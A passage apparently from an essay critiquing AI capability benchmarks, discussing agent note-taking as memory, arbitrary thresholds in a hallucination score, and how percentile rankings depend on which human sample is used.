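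An agent that keeps reliable notes and uses them at the right moment has a memory system that works, whatever its weights contain. Its use of notes matters when they fail in situations the test left out, such as when the agent has written down something false or doesn't realize that an old note applies. Testing those situations would be more informative than banning notes.

Finally, the thresholds for earning points are conventions. To earn the four points for avoiding hallucinations, a model has to give false answers less than 5% of the time on a set of factual questions. As written, this rule would give no points to a model that improved from 40% to 6%, but all four to one that improved from 5.1% to 4.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that any single score requires choices like these, and that other weights and tasks could be reasonable too. Publishing the narrower scores lets readers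 make different choices.

Percentiles avoid sudden jumps of this kind but depend on who is in the sample. Burnell and colleagues leave out adults who didn't complete secondary school, because they want to compare machines with people who have fully developed abilities. Including those adults would probably raise a system's percentile on many faculties without any change in the system.
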